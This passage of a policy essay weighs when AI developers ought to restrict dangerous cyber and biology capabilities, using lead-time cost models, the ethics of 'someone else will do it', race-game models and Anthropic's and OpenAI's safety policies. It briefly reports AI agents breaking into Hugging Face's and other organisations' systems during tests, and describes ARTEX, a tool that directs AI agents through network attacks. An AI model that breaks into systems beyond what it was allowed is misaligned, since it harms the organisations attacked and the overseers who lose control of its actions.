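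If Mythos Preview follows the pattern, an open-weight model should match it between August and November, four to seven months after April 2026. Moonshot AI released an early contender, Kimi K3, in July, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's testing centre, found it significantly below the newest closed models. Kimi K3 couldn't complete the hardest stages of turning a browser flaw into an attack. It did beat GLM-5.2, and The Decoder reports that it helped with offensive work without objecting.

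These estimates are only a rough guide to lead time. Two models can have the same average score even if only one can do the hardest task, which may be the dangerous one. AISI also measures the lag from the day a company released its closed model. The company may have had the model for months before that, in which case the true lead time would be longer than the lag. A secret theft of the weights or a successful distillation could shorten the lead time, and a past average can't predict either event.

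The lead time can also shrink without anyone building a better model. Toner worried that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. Something like this may have happened in July 2026, when a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a program that directs a team of AI agents through a network attack. Its stated purpose was penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its systems to find weak points. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) notes that the program contains no AI model and can run on Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Kimi and others. A criminal who loses an account with one company can switch to an open-weight model.

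Attackers were using the penetration-testing tool ARTEX by August. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike on a group linked to China that aimed the tool at more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers got into nine of them and continued the attack from inside. ARTEX's developer took the code down in October, but more than 12,000 copies already existed, and some are still in circulation. Google's researchers call the present use of such tools unsophisticated but effective. Defenders had practically no head start, because the developer released ARTEX to everyone on the same day.

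### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose that releasing a capability openly causes harm worth h a month until defences are ready, and that defenders who have the capability need D months to prepare them. The lead time is L months. A restriction deprives the public of benefits worth b a month. Vetting users and running the programme has a fixed cost F, which would include Anthropic's usage credits.

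If the developer releases the capability openly, attackers do harm for D months, so the total is h × D. If it gives the capability only to defenders, they can work undisturbed for L months. Attackers then have only D − L months left, or none at all if the lead time is longer than D. The restriction therefore prevents harm worth h × min(L, D), where min(L, D) is the smaller of the two numbers. The developer can lift the restriction as soon as a careless rival catches up or the defences are ready, so the public loses b × min(L, D) in benefits. The restriction is worth having if

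(h − b) × min(L, D) > F

Take h = 10, b = 3, D = 6 and F = 15, in any unit of value.

| Lead time in months | Harm prevented minus benefits lost | After the fixed cost of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −8 |
| 2 | 14 | −1 |
| 4 | 28 | +13 |
| 6 | 42 | +27 |
| 12 | 42 | +27 |

The restriction is worthwhile if it gains four months, but not if it gains only one. It breaks even at just over two months, so on these invented numbers any length of time in AISI's range would be long enough.

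Lead time beyond six months adds nothing here, because the defences are finished by then. A developer that plans around the average lead time can therefore overvalue restriction. Suppose it thinks the lead time is equally likely to be one month or 11. The average is six months, at which restriction would gain 27. But restriction loses 8 if the lead time is one month and gains 27 if it is 11, so the expected gain is only 9.5.

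The answer depends even more on h. In October 2026, Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* reported that security professionals agreed defenders have less time than before, but disagreed about how much damage would follow. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security stressed how quickly adversaries can now turn a flaw into a weapon. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file transfer tool curl, thought the flaws that AI finds tend to be exotic and hard to use. If Stenberg is right, h might be 5 instead of 10. Each month of restriction would then gain only 2, and even a full six months would gain 12, less than the fixed cost. On that view, the developer should release the capability however long its lead.

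Some evidence supports each side. Hackers have used ARTEX widely, which suggests that they find cheap automated attacks worthwhile. But those attacks mostly used leaked passwords and known weaknesses, and restricting the discovery of new flaws does little to stop such attacks. Nobody has a good estimate of h for a Mythos-class model in public hands, because the companies that have such models restrict them.

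### Withholding from defenders too

If the developer instead keeps the capability from everyone, defenders can't start the work that needs it, so they still have all of that work to do when the rival gets the capability. The three policies compare as follows when the lead time is four months and the defences take six months.

| Policy | Months in which attackers do harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
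| Open release | 1 to 6 | 60 |
| Access for defenders only | 5 and 6 | 20 |
| Access for nobody | 5 to 10 | 60 |

Withholding the capability from everyone delays the harm by four months but does not prevent any of it. During that time, the public loses 12 in benefits, and the developer may also have fixed costs.

That is a little too harsh, because defenders can do some things without the capability. Toner suggests teaching the operators of power grids and water systems what to expect and planning for recovery after a large attack, which require only a warning. Suppose defenders who have only a warning work at half speed. In four months they do two months' worth of preparation, which prevents harm worth 20. If the fixed cost is still 15, the total cost is 27, so withholding results in a net loss of 7. The defenders would need to work at more than about two thirds of full speed for withholding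 to be worthwhile.

The same calculation applies to a restriction with a short list of approved users. If the 50 organisations on the list can do only half the defensive work that the whole world would have done with open access, the developer loses 7 in the same way. Anthropic's expansion from about 50 partners to about 200 therefore matters a good deal. A bigger list speeds up the defence, but each new member is another chance for the capability to leak.

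Delay can be useful for other reasons. Defences may improve anyway, or a government may use the time to pass a law. But both depend on other people, and a developer that withholds a capability without warning anyone gives them no reason to act.

### Shortening the defenders' work

D varies between projects. Mozilla could fix hundreds of flaws in one release of Firefox because it pays engineers to work on the browser. For the open-source projects on Anthropic's dashboard, D is longer than any plausible lead time. Nearly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched an eighth of the flaws reported to them, and users still had to install those patches to be protected.

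Where the defences take longer than the lead time, finishing them a month sooner does as much good as delaying the attackers by a month. In the example, a lead time of four months leaves two months of harm, totalling 20. If more money for maintainers cuts D from six months to five, the harm falls to 10. That month may well be easier to gain by helping maintainers than by delaying rivals, since a developer can pay people to write patches but has little power over how fast other companies work. Anthropic funds some of this work through a partnership with the Open Source Security Foundation, which helps maintainers sort through bug reports.

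Rushing to protect systems can itself disrupt services. In October 2026 researchers disclosed flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a huge number of websites. Some operators, including European governments, took their sites offline because they didn't think they could patch them before attackers arrived. The following month, flights were cancelled and there were failures at Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and many people suspected a common cause. But Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found only one outage that officials had publicly tied to AI. In that case, the US National Security Agency lost an internal communications system while patching a flaw that researchers had found with heavy help from AI.

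The American government has been making D longer. Its main civilian cybersecurity agency has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, and in spring 2026 the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the agency's programmes. A developer's restriction can give such an agency a few months' notice, but the agency needs staff to act on it.

### Software and biology

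Software is a favourable case for this strategy. Once a maintainer has written a patch, computers around the world can download it, and each machine that installs it is permanently safe from that flaw. Biological defences are slower because they have to reach human bodies. Britain approved the first fully tested Covid vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, which was faster than for any previous vaccine against a new disease. Factories then had to make billions of doses, and nurses had to inject them.

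If defences against an engineered disease took 36 months instead of six, and the other numbers stayed the same, a lead time of four months would still prevent harm worth 40.

| | Harm under open release | Harm prevented by four months' lead | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, D = 6 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Biology, D = 36 | 360 | 40 | 320 |

The restriction is equally worthwhile in both cases, but it removes two thirds of the harm from software and only a ninth of the harm from biology. A few months' head start might be nearly enough to secure a browser, but it would do little to protect people from a new virus. The assumption of steady monthly harm also fits biology poorly, because most of the danger there lies in a single attack that may never happen but could kill millions of people.

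The case for restriction is also stronger in biology than in software. To find the flaws in a program, a defender has to do much the same work as an attacker, so withholding the capability hinders defenders too. But many biological defences don't depend on knowing how to make a particular virus. Toner's list, which she offers as a non-expert's sketch, includes stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring for outbreaks, and drugs that work against whole families of viruses. Public health officials can build up all of these while the dangerous details stay with a handful of researchers, so a developer that withholds instructions for making a virus may slow the defence very little.

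A restriction could still prevent large benefits, because a filter may also block ordinary biologists. Fable 5 sends certain biology questions to a weaker model, and some of the people asking will be working on vaccines.

Software attacks travel over the internet at almost no cost, but someone who wants to build a virus needs more than a model. They also have to obtain DNA and handle it in a laboratory. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests and refuse dangerous sequences, as Toner recommends. Screening would still work after an open-weight model could supply the biological knowledge, if nearly all suppliers took part.

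In 2025, Toner thought the buffer for one biological capability had already begun. OpenAI had just reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Defenders have had more than a year and a half since then. That is longer than any of the estimated lags for cyber skills, but only slightly more than half the 36 months in the example.

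## Whether restraint matters if a rival will do it anyway

A developer that expects a careless rival to catch up within days may see no point in holding a model back. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, applied the same reasoning to a whole country. He said America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. This is the replaceability argument. For a dangerous capability, it runs as follows:

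1. If we hold the capability back, a rival will release it at about the same time.
2. The rival's release will do at least as much harm as ours would have done.
3. Holding back costs us money and influence.
4. An act is wrong only if it leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been.
5. So we do no wrong by releasing, and holding back would be a sacrifice for nothing.

Whether a rival will follow, how much harm its version will do and what a developer loses by holding back are questions of fact. The claim about what makes an act wrong is a moral one, and someone can accept all the facts and still reject it. Bessent went beyond the conclusion that restraint is useless, adding that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters", which would make American restraint harmful too.

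### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams published the standard test case in 1973. In it, George has a new doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife has to support the family. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't take it because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably advance the research faster.

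If only the outcome matters, George should accept, because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive later. Williams doubted that this was right. He thought that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. If George judged his choices only by their outcomes, he would have to drop his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans made that efficient, which in Williams's view would leave him with no integrity.

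Williams didn't think this settled every case. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim meets a captain who has 20 captives lined up against a wall to be shot. If Jim shoots one of them, the captain will free the other 19. Williams supposed that Jim should shoot, though he denied that this was obvious. A developer that says the world is safer if it leads is claiming to be in Jim's position. But the developer has weaker evidence than Jim about what will happen if it holds back, because it can only forecast what its rival will do.

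Holding back also makes more difference when an AI developer does it than when George does. The laboratory has one vacancy, so if George steps aside, the number of weapons chemists stays the same. AI developers aren't competing for a single vacancy, so if one holds back, there is one fewer dangerous model in the world, even after the rival releases its own.

The comparison works better for employees. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he didn't want to contribute to what he saw as a race between his company and OpenAI to build systems people may be unable to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with him about the danger but said he believed the company was trying its best. Anthropic can presumably fill Coxon's job, as the laboratory can fill George's, but his resignation made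 the news, which staying quietly would not have done.

### A hundred bandits

Jonathan Glover addressed the excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl. The next time, their consciences trouble them, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone.

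Glover answers by dividing up the harm. Each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each of a hundred people, which adds up to one whole lunch, the same as before. Developers are in much the same position as the bandits on the second raid when each loosens a safeguard slightly and finds that its own change adds almost nothing to the total risk.

A bandit who stays at home saves one bean in every bowl, but if another bandit would take his place, he saves none. The argument that his small share of the harm still counts then gives him no reason to stay at home. Glover had more sympathy than Williams for judging acts by their results, and he accepted that "someone else will" could sometimes be a sound excuse. He thought people used it too readily because they ignored the side effects of refusing, such as encouraging others who are thinking of doing the same.

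### Delay, scale and example

A developer can use a rival as an excuse only if the rival is almost certain to act. Suppose a release would cause harm of 100, restraint would cause a loss of 4 in the same units, and the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival will release the capability regardless. Restraint then prevents harm of 10 on average, more than twice the loss it causes. It would stop being worthwhile only if the developer were more than 96% sure that the rival would release the capability.

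A developer that stands to profit from releasing a dangerous capability has a motive to overestimate the chance that a rival will release it anyway. The French physicists who published their fission results in 1939 had funding at stake, and they were quick to believe that the secret had already leaked.

Even a rival that is certain to act may take months to catch up, and defenders can use that time to fix flaws. Restraint may also reduce the total harm, because two releases can do more harm than one if the models have different strengths or if competition makes both cheaper for attackers. If the first developer's model is better than the rival's, holding it back leaves attackers with a weaker tool.

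Restraint may also influence what rivals do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes this influence, which he calls a "Race to the Top", central to his case for Anthropic, the company he runs. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. He concedes that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

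This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic leads others into two races, one towards better safety practices and the other towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He thinks that is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

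The argument can also be self-fulfilling. Two developers might both prefer to hold back, but each releases only because it expects the other to, which makes both expectations correct. If either had rejected the argument and held back, the other would have had no rival to cite as its reason for releasing.

### When the facts are on the developer's side

Suppose, though, that the rival really will act, at the same moment and with the same effect. The developer is then like one of two gunmen who shoot a man at the same time, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If an act is wrong only when it leaves someone worse off than he would otherwise have been, neither gunman did anything wrong. A principle with that implication is badly flawed.

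Derek Parfit proposed a solution in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that still judges acts by their consequences. He argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. If neither gunman had fired, the man would have lived, so both acted wrongly. Two developers that release the same dangerous capability on the same day are in the same position. The argument also gives Schmidtz an objection to the fisher who wants to set off one more charge of dynamite on a dying reef.

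Williams would reach the same verdict more directly, because on his view a developer is responsible for what it does, whatever its rivals would have done. His appeal to integrity applies less well to a company, which doesn't have lifelong convictions as George does. But courts already hold companies responsible for their own conduct, and few people would excuse a factory for poisoning a river because the factory next door would have done it.

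The moral reply gives the developer a reason not to release, but it doesn't protect anyone from the rival or settle how large a loss the developer must accept to avoid doing wrong itself. It is also weaker against Bessent than against someone who merely says that restraint is useless. If restraint would lead to a much worse outcome, as it would for Jim's captives, a developer can't dismiss that outcome as somebody else's doing.

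### Two payoff tables

How a developer should respond to a rival depends partly on what each stands to gain. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat careful AI development as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if they all took care, but competition gives each a reason to cut corners. They assume for the sake of analysis that companies want only profit, though they don't believe this and warn that treating companies this way may help make it true.

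Here are the payoffs for two developers, A and B, with A's listed first. Higher numbers are better.

| | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to release a dangerous capability or restrict it. If B restricts, A gets a payoff of 4 by releasing and 3 by restricting. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by restricting. A does better by releasing in either case, and so does B, so they both release and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restricting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from B to restrict doesn't help, because A would gain by releasing even if it trusted B completely.

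Now lower the payoff for releasing alone from 4 to 2.

| | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A releases** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by restricting if B restricts and by releasing if B releases. Both restricting and both releasing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects of the other. If A thinks B will restrict with probability p, restricting is worth 3p to A and releasing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A should restrict if p is greater than one half, so it only needs to believe that B is more likely to restrict than to release.

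Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, which is p in this example. The other four change the payoffs, and each of the following changes would lower the confidence that A needs from one half to one third:

- raising the payoff when both restrict from 3 to 4
- raising the payoff for restricting alone from 0 to 0.5
- lowering the payoff for releasing alone from 2 to 1
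- lowering the payoff when both release from 1 to 0.5

A developer would gain less by releasing a system while its rivals held back if courts made careless developers pay for the harm they caused, or if customers avoided unsafe products. Askell and colleagues doubt, however, that customers can tell which AI systems are safe. They also point out that in many industries the first company to market does worse than those that follow, so developers may overestimate the reward for rushing.

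It is not obvious which table describes AI companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework able to slow AI development, and that they acknowledged no company could slow down alone. That fits both tables, since a company that restricts alone gets nothing in either. The tables differ in whether a company would still release if it knew that everyone else would hold back.

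The same difficulty applies to the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training for six months. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that no company paused because none could be confident that the others would follow. That explanation fits the assurance table, since in a true prisoner's dilemma each company would have kept training even if it were confident that the others would pause. Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. The answer isn't clear from Amodei's essay, which rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but also because of AI's benefits.

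Restraint can be the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma if the developers play it repeatedly. Suppose each restricts until the other releases, and from then on always releases. If both keep restricting, each gets 3 every round. A developer that releases first gets 4 once and 1 in every later round. If there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, restricting is worth 30 in total on average, and releasing first only 13. Restricting is better whenever that chance is above one third. This works only if each developer can see what the other is doing. It also fails if a single release decides the outcome, as it might if the release were an open-weight model that nobody could recall.

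### Racing with and without knowledge of rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between AI developers. Each developer picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety. The fastest developer wins, and the probability that its AI works properly equals its level of safety. If the AI doesn't work properly, there is a disaster that hurts everyone.

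The developers also differ in enmity, the model's term for how much they mind losing. A developer values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the enmity. So a developer with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two developers know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.25, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.8, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.55. The follower does so because winning at that level is worth nearly 0.55 to it, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.5. The follower could then win only with a safety below 0.25, which is worth less to it than the 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 it gets from letting the leader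 win.

In general, the leader can afford a safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A close race between bitter rivals is therefore the most dangerous. Adding more developers can make it worse. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger can grow when developers know more about one another's capabilities, because those that learn they are nearly level cut back on safety the most.

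That would be a reason for secrecy about progress, but the result holds only if the fastest developer is certain to win, however small its advantage. In later work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let luck affect who wins. Their model includes "decisiveness", which is how much an advantage in capability improves the chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, developers gain so little from cutting safety that none of them do it, and the race is safe whatever they know. The race becomes more dangerous as decisiveness rises. At first, the danger is greatest when each developer knows only its own capability. Public knowledge of capabilities becomes the most dangerous condition only when decisiveness is high.

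Learning how far along rivals are can make AI developers either more or less careful. Developers that learn they are close to their rivals may cut corners to get ahead, but one that wrongly believed it was behind may feel less pressure to rush when it learns the truth. If luck matters enough to the outcome, even close competitors won't risk a disaster for a slightly better chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled a race in which the losers, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. Each developer then benefits less from its own caution and relies more on others to be careful. Developers that are behind become somewhat more careful, because their choices now matter even if they lose, but in the model this effect is weaker and the total risk rises. This version looks more realistic for software attacks, since a model that comes second can also break into a hospital's computers.

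It is unclear how decisive the race for AI is. Several companies sell leading AI systems at once, which suggests that a small lead isn't decisive. If AI systems begin to do most of the research on their own successors, a small lead might grow quickly, and public knowledge of who is ahead would become more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution against relying heavily on any one theoretical model, including theirs.

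*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. Competition between developers or states tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave competition a 16.6% chance of leading to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical countermeasures, they put that chance at 10% or less, but they still put the chance for dangerous capabilities above 10%. These figures are opinions, but they suggest that the experts thought people could make competition less dangerous.

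### When every developer means well

A dangerous capability can be released even if no developer is careless or greedy. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

Suppose five developers have a capability that would be harmful to release. Each studies the question honestly but has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five get it right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 67%.

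| Developers with the capability | At least one releases, 20% error each | At least one releases, 5% error each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.40 |

If the developers rely on the same tests, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance of a release will be lower than if their mistakes were independent. It will still be higher than for one developer alone, unless all their mistakes are identical.

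These numbers partly support the replaceability argument. If a developer holds back, there is still a 59% chance that at least one of the other four will release the capability. But there is a 41% chance that none of them will, and in that case the developer's restraint keeps the capability from being released.

The curse also gives a developer a reason to distrust its own optimism. If it thinks a release is safe, but four capable rivals have considered the same question and held back, it is probably the one that is mistaken. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that members of such a group should act as the group would, for instance by asking what a majority would decide. In the example, the chance that at least three of the five developers are wrong is only about 6%. A developer can apply this test without any agreement with its rivals, if it knows why they held back. If they did so to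 protect an existing product, their restraint is weak evidence about safety.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's safety policy used to depend much less on what rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. An earlier text, which PC Gamer quotes, said that this could require the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". But a footnote in version 2.1 already said that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another leading developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world.

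In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to the recommendations by itself.

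An appendix sets out what the company will do in particular situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
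| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | None specific to this case |

The replaceability argument is about the case in the last row. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing even in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and since April the policy has been clearer that the company remains free to do so. But the policy only permits such a pause, so nobody can hold the company to it.

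The two commitments to delay also apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The policy has no threshold for skill at breaking into computers. It would not have required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, which fits the company's statement that the decision did not come from the policy.

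Anthropic's procedures also cover the replaceability argument. If the company decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but goes ahead partly because rivals would pose that risk anyway, it must publicly explain how it compared itself with them, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to get the industry regulated. Its board and a separate trust must then approve the decision, which would normally need only two executives. These requirements make the argument harder to use casually, though they don't make it correct.

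*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, says its authors first reacted rather negatively to the February change, but notes that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the company is basically giving up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He credits it for admitting this openly, since quietly breaking the promise later would have been worse.

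The payoff tables suggest a partial defence of promises that depend on what rivals do. An unconditional promise gives a rival no reason to hold back, because the rival benefits from Anthropic's restraint either way. A promise to hold back if rivals do too offers the assurance needed in the second table. But Anthropic asks for strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. If there are four competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of having such safeguards, the chance that all four do is only 41%, and the chance of having strong evidence that they do is lower still.

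### What OpenAI has promised

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

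Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. Critics also found the framework loose in other respects. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI hadn't worked out how to respond to the framework's most dangerous category of capabilities.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival stops two companies with such clauses from undercutting each other endlessly, but it allows every careful developer to move down towards the least careful one. Suppose four developers have safeguards that score 10 and a fifth releases a model with safeguards that score 4. All four could drop to 5 and still be more protective. The least careful developer would then have set the pace for the industry, which Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

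The check on overall risk might prevent this, depending on how a company applies it. Once a dangerous model is available, each developer may find that relaxing its own safeguards adds very little risk. Each would be right about its own effect, as Glover's bandits were about the single beans they took, even though the combined harm could be large. The check would be more effective if it required the company to consider what would happen if all its competitors made the same adjustment.

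OpenAI may change or remove this clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks. In August, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Holding back without a guarantee

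Both companies have since shown more restraint than these clauses require. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company has paused some internal training and held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

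These decisions are evidence that a company can slow down even if its rivals don't, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence that one company's restraint leads others to follow, because both companies had their own reasons to be careful after embarrassing failures in the summer, when their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Each company can also end its pause when it likes.

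Anthropic's pause applies only to general release, so the company can keep building models. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wants to slow it down. He therefore accepts a form of the replaceability argument for building advanced models but, for the moment, rejects it for releasing them. These positions are compatible because a company can keep up with its rivals by continuing to build, while withholding its newest models from the public, including attackers.

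## What is owed to people not yet born

Anthropic's pause affects its customers and would-be attackers today. But a capability that nobody can withdraw once it is released, or a cure that arrives years late, also affects people who won't be born for decades. They can't bargain with today's developers or pay them to be careful, so their only protection is the duty that people alive now accept towards them.

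### Whether the proviso covers them

Locke required anyone who claims a natural resource as property to leave "enough and as good" for others, but this condition doesn't specify when the others live. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* suggests that he mainly had his contemporaries in mind. He thought the world had enough land for twice its inhabitants, and in the seventeenth century he couldn't foresee how one generation's overuse would harm the next.

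That may explain why Locke said little about later generations, but it doesn't justify leaving them out. In 1987 the philosopher John Sanders asked what argument could require people to leave enough for one another while "shrugging off such concern for future generations". If the point of the proviso is that one person's taking shouldn't make others worse off, it is hard to see why it should matter when those others are born. Schmidtz, who quotes Sanders's question, adds that Locke judged any use of resources by whether it preserved humankind, which includes future people.

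Permanent harm is especially serious on this reading. Suppose someone uses an AI model to design a virus that becomes established in wild animals and kills 10,000 people a year from then on. People alive at the time would live with the threat for a few decades, but every later generation would live with it for life.

In 1995 the philosopher Clark Wolf used the proviso to argue that the validity of present property rights depends partly on how the institution of property is likely to affect future people, and that their interests sometimes take precedence over an owner's claims. If he is right, a developer's ownership of a dangerous model isn't enough to justify publishing it, or to justify withholding it if future people would badly need what it could do. Wolf was writing about natural resources, though, and his argument may be weaker for things that exist only because someone worked to make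 them.

### Equal shares for everyone who will ever live

Otsuka's rule that appropriators must leave everyone else able to acquire an equally advantageous share becomes hard to apply once "everyone else" includes the unborn. A field of 100 hectares gives 100 people a hectare each, but 100,000 people only ten square metres each. Gildea, in *The Proper Meaning of Private Property*, points out that nobody can put a limit on how many people will ever live, so equal shares for all of them would be infinitely small. If only the first generation divides the world, it may use everything up, but if society keeps redistributing everything as new people arrive, nobody has much that can be called property.

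Otsuka's solution is to weaken ownership to what he calls a "lifetime leasehold". People may use a resource and keep others away from it while they live, but they may not completely destroy it, give it away or leave it to their heirs, so the next generation can divide it again. Gildea largely agrees, but he objects that Otsuka imagines each generation dying just as the next is born, when real generations overlap. A baby may be born when living owners already hold everything, so that the baby and the owners have claims to the same land. Gildea would resolve this by also denying owners the right to earn income from their property.

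Under Otsuka's view, people are like leaseholders, who may do almost anything whose effects end with the lease but may not cause irreversible damage. This makes it one of the strictest views about permanent harm, at least when the harm is to something natural, such as a reef. It applies less to the security of software, because people made the software.

### Savings and substitutes

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked how much each generation should save for later ones. He imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing which generation they belong to. They would pick a rate of saving that they'd want all earlier generations to have followed. They wouldn't demand great sacrifices from the poor to enrich their descendants, because they might live early, in a poor society. They also wouldn't let the early generations spend everything, because they might live late.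 Rawls concluded that societies should save more as they grow richer, until just institutions are secure. After that, each generation has to maintain those institutions but needn't keep making its successors richer.

Under this "just savings" principle, a permanent harm is unjust if it undermines just institutions or the resources they depend on. A capability that let people take over governments could do that, as could one that left courts unable to trust any recording. But if a restriction only slows growth, leaving people in 2060 somewhat poorer than they might have been but still with just institutions, they have no complaint under Rawls's principle.

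The economist Robert Solow argued in a 1991 lecture that each generation owes later ones a general capacity to live well, not any particular resource. A generation may burn its oil if it leaves machines and knowledge that serve people just as well. He made exceptions for a few irreplaceable things, such as Yosemite.

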